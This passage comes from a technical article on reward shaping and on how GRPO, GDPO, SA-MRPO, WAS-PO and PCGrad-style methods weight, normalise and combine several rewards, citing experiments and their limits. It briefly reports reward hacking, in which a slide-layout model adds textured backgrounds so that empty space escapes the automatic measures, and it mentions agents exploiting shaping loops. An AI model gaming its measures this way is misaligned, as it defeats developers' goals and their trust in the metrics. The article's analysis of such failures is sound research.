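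The velocity reward, which failed, is closer to the potential-based form than the speed reward. The car's velocity equals its change in position at each step, so position acts as the potential. Position is a misleading potential because the car has to back up the opposite slope before it can escape. The speed reward has the same flaw as the bicycle reward, since the car could keep earning it by swinging back and forth until time ran out. It probably worked because gaining speed also carried the car out of the valley. Removing the acceleration penalty may have helped too, since an agent trained on time alone also reached the goal.

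Performance on the prioritised objective also fell in the speed experiments. The average escape took 111 steps when time had 70% of the weight, 149 at 90% and 178 at 100%. Gupta seems to have trained only one agent per setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Discounting could also explain the slower escapes. From the start of an episode, escaping in 111 steps instead of 178 improves the discounted time return by less than 0.0001, so the time objective alone gave the agent almost nothing to learn from. Designers should try a higher discount factor before adding a shaping reward to such a task.

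### Checks before and after adding a shaping reward

Before training:

1. **Score the null policy.** Run the score comparison test on the original rewards. If the null policy beats the reference policy, change the weights or the discount factor first.
2. **Check both ends of the episode.** Set the potential to zero at the end, including when time runs out. With a curved utility function, set it to zero at the start too.
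3. **Test some loops.** Calculate the discounted shaping reward for several round trips, after any transform. Each should earn exactly as much as waiting in the starting state for the same number of steps. If a loop earns more, the agent may repeat it forever, and if it earns less, the reward discourages exploration.

During and after training:

4. **Log the shaping reward separately.** With a potential-based reward, its discounted total should equal −Φ(s_0) in every episode. Any other total means there is an error in the code. With other shaping rewards, a total that keeps rising while the original return stays flat suggests that the agent has found a loop.
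5. **Measure the original objectives.** Leave the shaping reward out of the evaluation.
6. **Train a control group without shaping.** Use the same seeds and number of steps, and compare final results as well as learning speed. If the agents with a potential-based reward learn more slowly, the potential is probably misleading.
7. **Vary the curiosity bonus.** Include a weight of zero in the sweep. If a larger bonus leads the agent to visit more states but lowers the prioritised objective's return, reduce the bonus or make curiosity a separate objective with a lower priority.

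## Normalising several rewards in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on several rewards also use weights to set priorities. A model that solves mathematics problems might earn one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. But popular training methods rescale the rewards before every update, which can weaken or cancel the chosen weights.

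### From rewards to advantages

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) treats each question separately:

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the question.
2. The training program scores answer j on every objective and adds the weighted rewards: R_j = w_1 r_1j + … + w_n r_nj.
3. It subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage: A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R).
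4. It makes every token (a word or piece of a word) more probable in answers with a positive advantage and less probable in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can profitably move a token's probability.

GRPO uses the group average as the baseline in this policy-gradient update, so it needs no separate network to estimate values. The division in step 3 cancels any factor common to all the weights, so only their ratios can matter. Multiplying every weight by ten, for example, changes nothing, unlike in the earlier softmax model.

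Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalising before adding. Their method (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) calculates a separate advantage for each objective k and then combines them:

A_kj = (r_kj − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

A_j = w_1 A_1j + … + w_n A_nj

The program then normalises these sums over the whole batch of questions by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the updates about the same size however many rewards there are. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some training runs failed to converge.

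### Two answers to one question

The difference is easiest to see with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The table gives each answer's advantage when the rewards are weighted equally, before GDPO's batch step.

| Total rewards | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

For totals of 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are ±0.5/0.71 = ±0.71. GRPO gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2, because doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation. Under GDPO, the answer that meets both objectives gets +0.71 for each, or +1.41 in total, and the other answer gets −0.71 for each.

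With two answers, GRPO therefore keeps only the order of the weighted totals. Suppose one answer is correct but too long and the other is wrong but short, with a weight of w on correctness and 1 on length. The correct answer gets +0.71 whether w is 1.01 or 100. Under GDPO, it gets 0.71 × (w − 1), which is 0.007 when w is 1.01 and 70 when w is 100.

If both answers are wrong and only one is short, GRPO gives the short one an advantage of +0.71, even if length has a hundredth of the weight of correctness. With that weighting, GDPO gives it +0.007.

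Like GRPO, GDPO can give the same advantage to answers that meet different objectives. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers with a total reward of 1 each, where two meet one objective and the third meets the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does too, although Liu and colleagues write that it would not. One reward is 1 exactly where the other is 0, so the two normalised advantages cancel.

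### What a weight is worth after normalisation

With more than two answers, the size of a weight matters again under GRPO, but so does the spread of the reward it multiplies. Writing σ_k for the standard deviation of objective k within the group, we can rewrite GRPO's advantage in terms of the separate advantages that GDPO uses:

A_j = Σ w_k (r_kj − mean(r_k)) / std(R) = Σ (w_k σ_k / std(R)) A_kj

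The divisor std(R) is the same for every objective, so the influence of objective k is proportional to w_k σ_k. This is its effective weight. (Correlation between the rewards changes it further.)

A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If the model meets a hard objective 1% of the time and an easy one half the time, the standard deviations of their rewards are about 0.10 and 0.50. If a developer triples the weight on the hard objective, the effective weights (weight times standard deviation) are 0.30 and 0.50, so the easy objective still has more influence. The hard objective needs about five times the weight of the easy one to have equal influence.

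Rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing its weight. If one reward runs from −3 to 3 and another from 0 to 1, the first will usually dominate the total even when both weights are 1.

### Groups without a single success

The figure of 0.10 applies to a long series of answers, but GRPO and GDPO compare answers in small groups. In a group of eight, the chance that no answer meets the hard objective is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. When this happens, all eight answers get the same reward for that objective, so their advantage on it is zero regardless of its weight.

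Under GRPO, the easy objective's weight also has no effect in these groups. Only the easy reward varies, so its weight appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. The model therefore trains on the easy objective alone, at full strength, in about nine groups out of ten.

Most of the remaining groups contain exactly one success on the hard objective. Suppose the successful answer also meets the easy objective, as do three of the other seven. With a weight of 3 on the hard objective, GRPO gives the successful answer an advantage of 2.30. A weight of 30 raises this only to 2.47, because no answer in a group of eight can have a normalised score above 7/√8 (about 2.47). GDPO gives the same answer 8.4 with a weight of 3 and 75 with a weight of 30.

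In a group where half the answers meet the easy objective and none meets the hard one, each easy success gets an advantage of 0.94 under either method. So with a weight of 3, the rare success counts about 2.5 times as much as an easy one under GRPO and nine times as much under GDPO, whose batch step preserves the ratio. A large weight can therefore make up for rarity under GDPO, but the updates then depend heavily on a few lucky answers.

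Larger groups help under both methods, but slowly. With 64 answers per group, 53% of groups still contain no success, and reducing that to 10% takes about 230 answers per group.

### How GDPO performed

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, where a model must call the right software functions in a required format. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, for 100 steps with four answers per question, and repeated each condition five times.

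The smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The larger model gained less from GDPO, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%.

They also tested a simpler change, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so that a group of answers with total rewards of 0 and 2 produces larger advantages than a group with totals of 0 and 1. The smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but scored 0% on format. One possible reason is that the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, and without the division the format reward stays comparatively small, whereas ordinary GRPO scales up format differences whenever all the answers are equally correct.

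The mathematics experiments used three models trained for 500 steps with 16 answers per question. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, followed by the percentage of answers over the length limit.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
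| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8, then 91.5 | 23.1, then 10.8 | 29.4, then 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4, then 85.6 | 50.2, then 2.1 | 53.1, then 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7, then 71.3 | 54.6, then 2.5 | 56.9, then 0.1 |

Both methods lowered accuracy on AIME, and GRPO lowered it more. In the score comparison test with equal weights, the untrained 7B model scores 0.554 for accuracy and 0.144 for length, a total of 0.70, while the GRPO model totals 1.48 and the GDPO model 1.53. Losing some accuracy was therefore worthwhile under the chosen rewards. But GDPO beat GRPO on both objectives, so on these problems at least, GRPO had not found the best policy for those weights.

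Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO. Under GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers became much longer.

GDPO's accuracy results are more mixed than Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that it consistently outperforms GRPO. Across the three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. It had fewer overlong answers in all 15. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for mathematics, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

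The code results also depend on the number of rewards. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, that lead almost disappeared. GDPO was ahead on one benchmark, tied on another and slightly behind on two, although it still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers than GRPO on all four. The extra reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on every benchmark, by as much as 3.3 points, while GRPO's rose on three.

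### Lower weights that barely changed the priority

Liu and colleagues next tried to put correctness first by lowering the weight on length. They trained the 7B model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, keeping the weight on correctness at 1.

Lowering the weight had little effect. As the weight fell, the share of overlong answers on AIME was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9% under GRPO, and 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9% under GDPO, compared with 85.6% for the untrained model. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 54.7% under GDPO, but even at a quarter of the original weight it remained below the untrained model's 55.4%.

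They conclude that a model tends to pursue the easier objective unless that objective's weight is small enough to offset the difference in difficulty. GRPO's normalisation would contribute to this, because the length weight cancels in every group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

But correct optimisation could explain much of the result. An answer within the limit earns the length weight even if it is wrong, so a longer answer is worth writing only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than that weight. This can never happen at a weight of 1, and at 0.5 the chance has to rise by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to offer such a gain, so a perfect learner would also write very few overlong answers at weights from 0.5 to 1. At 0.25, the required gain is only 25 points, and the number of overlong answers clearly rose there. On this reading, the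 fault is in the reward specification, and the developer needs to lower the length weight further or change the reward.

### Rewarding length only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that an answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. More generally, the model receives the easy reward only when the hard reward reaches a threshold t.

Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time within the length limit and 30% of the time with a longer answer. With a length weight of 0.5, the original rewards average 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for short answers and 0.3 for long ones, so the best policy is to keep answers short. The conditioned reward gives the length bonus only to correct answers, so short answers average 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 while long ones still average 0.3, and the best policy is to use the extra length. Conditioning also prevented most of the early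 fall in correctness.

The table shows the 7B model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the percentage of its answers that exceeded the limit. The untrained model scored 68.0%, and 54.2% of its answers exceeded the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3, then 0.9 | 68.8, then 0.2 | 68.3, then 10.7 | 70.4, then 4.9 |
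| 0.75 | 67.8, then 1.0 | 68.7, then 0.5 | 70.0, then 14.6 | 70.4, then 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 68.7, then 0.9 | 68.6, then 0.5 | 70.4, then 17.1 | 70.8, then 12.3 |
| 0.25 | 68.8, then 2.1 | 69.3, then 1.6 | 70.6, then 20.2 | 71.2, then 13.8 |

With the conditioned reward, lowering the weight steadily increased the number of long answers, so the weight could now be used to control length. At a weight of 0.25, conditioning added 1.8 points of accuracy under GRPO and 1.9 under GDPO, while switching from GRPO to GDPO added only 0.5 or 0.6. At a weight of 1, conditioning helped only under GDPO. For a developer who prioritises accuracy, the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the order of normalisation, although GDPO reached the same accuracy with fewer long answers.

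These models already solved most of the problems, so they often met the condition. If a model succeeds only 1% of the time, conditioning also removes nearly all of the easy reward. 92% of groups of eight then have no signal for either objective, so the model may learn neither. The original length reward would at least have taught it to be brief.

Conditioning is most harmful when a model must meet the easy objective before it can meet the hard one. For example, if a program can only check answers in a certain format, a model that hasn't learned the format never gets credit for being correct. If the format reward also depends on correctness, the model earns neither reward and has no signal to learn from. A format reward should therefore be unconditional, at least until the model has learned the format.

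For other easy rewards, a developer can set a lower threshold, such as passing half of the tests, or begin with easier questions. They can also add the condition only after the success rate has risen. In their code experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when every test passed, but the main reward still gave partial credit for each test, so the model always had something to learn from.

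Penalising unwanted shortcuts can also reduce the variety of outputs a model tries. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to lay out presentation slides. The model learned to exploit the automatic measures, for instance by adding textured backgrounds so that empty space no longer counted as empty. They report, without giving figures, that explicit penalties made the model quickly abandon error-prone patterns, which collapsed the range of layouts it tried. This resembles the deterrence model. They kept the rewards and changed the measures so that the shortcuts no longer worked.

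### A reward too weak to be heard

*Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already described unequal spread among rewards in image generation, where one reward might measure the accuracy of the text in an image and another its colour. The method also normalises each reward separately before combining them, so that the reward with the largest variance does not dominate.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured this dominance directly in *Two is better than one*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The first reward for each answer was the share of the model's sampled answers that agreed with it, plus a small bonus for format. The second was the model's confidence in its own tokens. Each reward had a weight of 0.5.

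At every training step, the loss was split into the parts due to each reward, and the size of each part's gradient was calculated with respect to the log-probabilities of the generated tokens. This takes much less computation than calculating each gradient with respect to all the network's parameters. Since the same derivatives connect the log-probabilities to the parameters for both rewards, a large difference in gradient size between the rewards should roughly carry over to the parameters.

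Adding the rewards before normalising made the gradient from the confidence reward 10 to 20 times as large as the one from the agreement reward. The agreement reward had almost no influence despite having half the nominal weight, as the formula for effective weight predicts. Normalising each reward first made the two gradients similar in size.

The imbalance also affected accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With separate normalisation, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. With combined normalisation, it peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. Each figure comes from a single run.

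A developer could also correct the balance by hand, dividing each weight by its reward's typical standard deviation. But these standard deviations change during training, so the developer would need to update the weights regularly.

Exploration collapsed even with balanced gradients. The confidence reward encourages the model to make its next token more predictable, the opposite of an entropy bonus. When the model trained on this reward alone, its entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 within 60 steps, and its answers shrank from about 990 tokens to 100. Training on both rewards with GDPO's normalisation delayed the collapse, but accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260.

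Joarder and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a penalty on changes to the 2% of tokens they considered most responsible for the loss of entropy. With the penalty, accuracy was still 64.9% at step 340. A 3-billion-parameter model kept most of its GSM8K accuracy for 340 steps without the penalty, so the collapse also depends on the model. Although GDPO can restore the influence of a weak reward, it can't fix a reward that discourages exploration.

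### Objectives the model has already mastered

Separate normalisation can, however, give too much influence to an objective that needs little further work. If a model follows the required format 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no format error and so give no signal about format. In most of the others, one answer has an error and gets a normalised reward of −2.47 for it, before weighting. This mirrors the hard objective that the model meets 1% of the time. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, but the average reward distinguishes an objective the model has mastered from one it has barely begun to learn.

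Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the average to adjust GDPO's weights during training. Their method, SA-MRPO, calculates each objective's saturation s, which is its average reward in the batch as a fraction of the possible range. It then replaces the weight w with

w × (1 − s)^γ

where the developer chooses γ. Suppose format has a saturation of 0.9 and correctness 0.4, with equal starting weights. With γ = 1, the new weights are 0.1 and 0.6. An answer with an advantage of +1 on format and −0.5 on correctness gets +0.5 under GDPO, so the model becomes more likely to repeat it. Under SA-MRPO, it gets 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the model becomes less likely to do so.

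Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, take a similar approach with a model that judges other models' answers. The format reward levelled off after about 50 steps, while the model was still learning the other objectives. The researchers set a target for each reward, raise its weight when the average is below target, and lower it more slowly when the average is above. They keep each weight within upper and lower limits so that no objective takes over or disappears. They report that these adaptive weights outperformed fixed ones.

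Neither method helps when a group contains no success, since zero times a larger weight is still zero. If the model can't improve a reward that is still well below its maximum, SA-MRPO keeps giving that reward a high weight. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the model will keep what it has learned once the weight falls.

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues found that models trained with SA-MRPO were more accurate than those trained with GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one training run per setting. The SA-MRPO models also produced more overlong answers in 10 of the 15. On the 2024 AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% before training, 16.5% after training with SA-MRPO, and 11.5% after training with GDPO.

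GDPO did worse in a test with a stricter length reward, which began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. Wang and colleagues trained a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, using two or three runs per method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
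| Untrained | 50.0 | 60.0 | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 22.2 | 70.9 | 42.6 | 487 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 49.9 | 856 |

GDPO improved results on the easier MATH500 problems but more than halved accuracy on AIME. GRPO's average was even lower, at 33.2%, but that run had additional reward terms, so the results aren't directly comparable.

GDPO did optimise its rewards, despite the loss. On problems from the same collection as the training data, it raised the average correctness reward from 0.327 in the untrained model to 0.448, with a length reward of 0.997. SA-MRPO reached 0.533 and 0.923. If the two rewards count equally, the totals are almost the same, at 1.445 for GDPO and 1.456 for SA-MRPO. SA-MRPO seems mainly to have produced a different trade-off, with more correct answers but longer ones. A GDPO run with a smaller fixed weight on length would show how much of SA-MRPO's gain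 in correctness requires weights that change during training.

Separate normalisation can also magnify noise. Suppose all four answers in a group are short enough for the full length reward, but a faulty program gives one of them zero. GDPO normalises this error like any other difference, so that answer gets −1.5 for length before weighting. Under GRPO, the error would have less effect if another reward varied more within the group.

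Wang and colleagues tested this kind of error by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed share of answers. An error rate of 10% barely affected any method. At 30%, GDPO's correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points, about half of its gain from training, while SA-MRPO's fell by 2.1 points with γ = 0.75. DVAO, another method that accounts for each reward's variance, lost 10.2 points, almost its entire gain. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that a developer should check how reliable an easy reward is before giving it the same influence as a hard one.

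## Handling correlated and conflicting objectives

GDPO gives every reward the same spread before adding them, but it doesn't adjust for correlations between them. Suppose a developer trains a model on three normalised rewards with a weight of 1 each. Two come from separate checks of whether an answer is correct, and the third is for brevity. If the two checks always agree, correctness has an effective weight of 2, while brevity has a weight of 1.

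### How correlation changes a weight

Most rewards overlap only partly. If two normalised rewards have weights a and b and a correlation of ρ, their weighted sum has a covariance of a + bρ with the first reward and b + aρ with the second. These covariances measure how closely the sum follows each reward. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8, they are 1.24 and 1.10, so the sum follows the second reward almost as closely as the first, even though the second has less than a third of the weight.

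Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect with a different calculation in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. They split the rewards into uncorrelated components, each matched as closely as possible to one of the original rewards, and calculate each component's weight in the sum. These effective weights are Σ^(1/2) w, where w is the vector of chosen weights and Σ is the rewards' correlation matrix. In one of their experiments, the rewards for accuracy and format had weights of 1 and 0.5 and an average correlation of 0.645. The effective weights are 1.11 and 0.81, so format has nearly three quarters as much influence as accuracy, instead of half.

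Whether correlated rewards need correcting depends on what the weights mean. No correction is needed if the developer wants the largest weighted sum of the actual rewards, because an answer that earns two rewards should get credit for both. Olaleye and colleagues instead hold that a weight of 0.3 on length shouldn't grow just because length moves with accuracy. Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlation by multiplying the normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2) before applying the weights, a step called whitening.

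### When removing the correlation reverses a reward

Whitening can make the model worse at one of its objectives on purpose. For two rewards with weights a > b, WAS-PO in effect replaces the weights with

v_a = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

v_b = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

As ρ approaches 1, the second fraction grows without limit, and v_b becomes negative once ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55.

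| Correlation | Weight on the heavier reward | Weight on the lighter reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | −2.01 |

If the heavier reward is for accuracy and the lighter one for format, then at a correlation of 0.98 a correct answer gets a larger advantage in the wrong format than in the right one.

The threshold falls as the weights become more unequal. It is 1 for equal weights, so they never cause a reversal. It drops to 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and to 0.20 for weights of 1 and 0.1. A developer who strongly prioritises one objective is therefore more likely to reverse another. The heavier reward always keeps a positive weight, so the direct danger is to lower-ranked objectives. Safety could be one of these, and Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless the developer prevents its weight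 from going negative.

### Higher training reward, but no gain on new problems

Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software functions for 500 steps, with eight prompts per step and four answers per prompt. They rewarded accuracy (weight 1.0), format (0.5), length (0.3) and structure (0.2), but counted the last three only if the accuracy reward was positive. This conditioning helped in the GDPO experiments on answer length, but here it was the main source of correlation between the rewards.

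The table shows the weighted reward averaged over training, followed by the final model's accuracy score on 500 prompts it hadn't trained on. Training rewards are comparable only within a row, because each added reward raises the maximum.

| Rewards | Seeds | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | 7 | 0.986, then 0.479 | 0.985, then 0.474 | 0.970, then 0.457 |
| Accuracy, format, length | 7 | 1.013, then 0.397 | 1.089, then 0.446 | 1.130, then 0.438 |
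| All four | 3 | 1.116, then 0.519 | 1.257, then 0.516 | 1.306, then 0.486 |

With three and four rewards, WAS-PO earned nearly 4% more training reward than GDPO and was ahead in all ten paired runs. But its accuracy on new prompts was no better than GDPO's with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four, though the four-reward accuracy figures come from only two seeds. GRPO, the simplest of the three methods, matched or slightly beat GDPO on new prompts with two and four rewards.

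Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also mixes two changes. Besides whitening the rewards, WAS-PO normalises each one over the whole batch instead of among the answers to one prompt. They ran a control with batch normalisation but no whitening, though only with two rewards and three seeds. The control scored 0.965 in training, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO on the same seeds. Batch normalisation therefore seems to explain why WAS-PO fell behind with two rewards, but the gap between the control and WAS-PO is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

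No such control exists for three or four rewards, so something other than whitening may have raised the training reward. GDPO may instead have magnified small differences in length, as it can magnify noise. When all four answers to a prompt earned the length reward, their scores lay between 0.61 and about 0.76. Batch normalisation divides such small gaps by the much larger spread across the batch.

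### A model that learned to drop the format

The predicted reversal occurred when the same model trained on school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward with weight 1.0, and a correct answer in the requested format earned a second reward with weight 0.3. Since nearly all correct answers were in the requested format, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 at step 10, far above the threshold of 0.55.

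Under WAS-PO, the average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500. Accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81 under WAS-PO but reached 0.86 under GDPO, where every correct answer was in the right format by the end. Accuracy, the prioritised objective, therefore also did worse with whitening, at least in training. All figures are averages over three seeds.

Dropping the format did not lower the model's accuracy, because the grading program accepted the last number in the text if it found no formatted answer. WAS-PO was also slow to react, because it uses a running average of past correlations. As the format reward fell, the true correlation dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, which is below the threshold. Olaleye and colleagues calculate that the running average could not have fallen below 0.55 before step 58 unless the correlation in new batches had turned negative.

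One proposed diagnostic is to log an inversion index, which is the size of the most negative weight after whitening divided by the largest positive weight. It is zero when no weight is negative. In the mathematics run, it was 2.01/2.94, or about 0.69, at step 10. In the tool-calling runs, it was 0, 0.15 and 0.23 for two, three and four rewards, based on average correlations.

Any index value above zero means the method is working against one of the rewards, but its size doesn't predict how much harm will follow. If all the correlations in the three- and four-reward runs had peaked together, the index would have reached 1.01 and 0.82, yet none of those runs collapsed. The length reward varied so little among accepted answers that reversing it hardly mattered. Developers should plot each reward's average next to the index and look for a falling reward with a negative weight. Olaleye and colleagues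 suggest setting negative weights to zero or switching off whitening when this happens, but have tested neither. Merging two nearly identical rewards before training avoids the problem.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) takes a less risky approach. It keeps GRPO's weighted total for each answer and changes only the divisor, so that rewards with a large scale don't dominate the adjustment for correlation. Because the divisor is positive and shared, it can't reverse a reward and affects only how strongly the model learns from each prompt.

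### Gradients that point in opposite directions

Improving one objective can also make another worse. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest. Suppose the depot robot's policy has two parameters, with a gradient of (1, 0) for deliveries and (−2, 2) for avoiding breakages. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1 × (−2) + 0 × 2 = −2. A negative total means the gradients conflict, so a small step along either one makes the other objective worse.

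PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. It replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

and changes g₂ in the same way. This operation is called projection. Here it turns the two gradients into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2). A designer who prioritises deliveries can instead use one-sided projection, which leaves the delivery gradient alone and changes only the breakage gradient. The table shows how fast each objective initially improves under each update, calculated as the product of the update and the objective's original gradient.

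| Update | Direction | Deliveries | Avoiding breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery gradient alone | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 |
| Plain sum | (−1, 2) | −1 | 6 |
| Projection of both gradients | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 4 |
| One-sided projection | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |

Simply adding the two gradients makes deliveries worse because the breakage gradient is larger. Projecting both gradients fixes this, but deliveries improve only half as fast as they would under their own gradient. In general, each objective improves at 1 − c² of the rate its own gradient would give, where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. At a cosine of −0.9, that is only 19%. Ordinary PCGrad therefore slows progress on both objectives, while one-sided projection keeps the prioritised objective improving at its full rate.

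PCGrad can partly undo a large weight. If the designer multiplies the delivery weight by ten, the delivery gradient becomes (10, 0), and the plain sum is (8, 2). Projecting both gradients gives (5, 5) + (0, 2) = (5, 7), so deliveries improve at a rate of 5 instead of 8. One-sided projection gives (10, 2), a rate of 10. A designer who has given an objective a large weight should therefore avoid projecting both gradients.

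Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORPG* that the one-sided guarantee applies only to the combined gradient, before any shared regularisation and before the optimiser changes the step. The guarantee also covers only small steps and depends on gradients that the agent estimates from limited data. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows that, with three or more objectives, ordinary PCGrad can produce an update that still opposes one of them.

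Projection also does not help an agent that has stopped exploring. If the robot no longer approaches the shelves, its data contain no deliveries and the estimated delivery gradient is close to zero. Projection then has nothing to protect, and the breakage gradient alone determines the update.

### Projection in robot training

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, tested projection on simulated robots. Rewards for such robots often add up ten or more terms. Some measure progress on the task, such as walking speed, while others discourage wasteful or jerky movement. Their method, GCR-PPO, estimates a separate value, advantage and gradient for each term. If a task term conflicts with a movement term, GCR-PPO changes only the movement term's gradient. If two terms of the same kind conflict, it changes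 both gradients symmetrically.

GCR-PPO earned an average of 4.6% more total reward than ordinary PPO across 13 standard tasks, with ten seeds per task. It did better on ten of the tasks. Four of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. Two tasks, a running humanoid (19%) and a walking robot that also handles objects (34%), account for almost 90% of the combined gain, while the other 11 improved by an average of only 0.6%. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients (rank correlation 0.74).

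They then added up to four style objectives to the running task and up to six to a throwing task, such as keeping the hips within a height range. GCR-PPO beat PPO in all 74 versions of the running task, by an average of 80%, and in 73 of 99 versions of the throwing task, by an average of 2.6%. These averages, like the 4.6%, use a symmetric measure that divides the difference between the two scores by their mean.

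Munn and colleagues scored PPO and GCR-PPO on the same total reward, so by the score comparison test, PPO had a learning failure wherever GCR-PPO clearly won. Changing the weights might only have hidden that failure. They observed that PPO often optimised a single term as they added objectives. They reported totals and win rates, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the task terms that GCR-PPO protects.

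The priority rule mattered a great deal on the tasks with added objectives. A version without it, which treated all the terms symmetrically, did just as well on the 13 standard tasks, with an average gain of 4.8%. But its gain on the running task was 30.5% instead of 79.7%, and on the throwing task it scored 65% below PPO.

GCR-PPO also tended to make the policy less random during training, which could itself cause exploration to collapse. Munn and colleagues countered this by tuning the entropy bonus separately for each method and task. A designer who adds projection to an existing training program should do the same. GCR-PPO's extra calculations slowed training by up to 54%.

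In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a case where task performance was much worse with PCGrad. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk at a set speed in a set direction while a user adjusted five aspects of its style, such as energy use and step width. The task reward had a fixed weight. With three seeds per method, adding the rewards before learning gave an average task score of 0.761, while PCGrad gave 0.393. PCGrad's gradient projection probably wasn't the main cause, because a method that also kept the objectives separate until late in the update, but didn't use projection, scored 0.414.

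Fang and colleagues used one-sided projection in language-model training to prioritize correctness over brevity. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, the highest accuracy of the methods they compared, and its answers were shorter than before training. Their method also rebalances gradients that agree, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of projection. When they tested the two parts separately on helpfulness and safety, the rebalancing contributed more than the projection.

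*CORD* (2026) trains agents on rewards and on another model's outputs at the same time, and lets the developer choose which of the two objectives to protect. Protecting each objective in turn is a useful test for any pair. If protecting an objective doesn't improve its return, gradient conflict probably isn't limiting it.

### Combining objectives inside PPO

Conflicts also interact with clipping, which PPO uses to limit its updates. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If the action has a positive advantage, PPO stops pushing its probability up once the ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.2. If the advantage is negative, PPO stops pushing the probability down once the ratio falls below a lower limit, typically 0.8.

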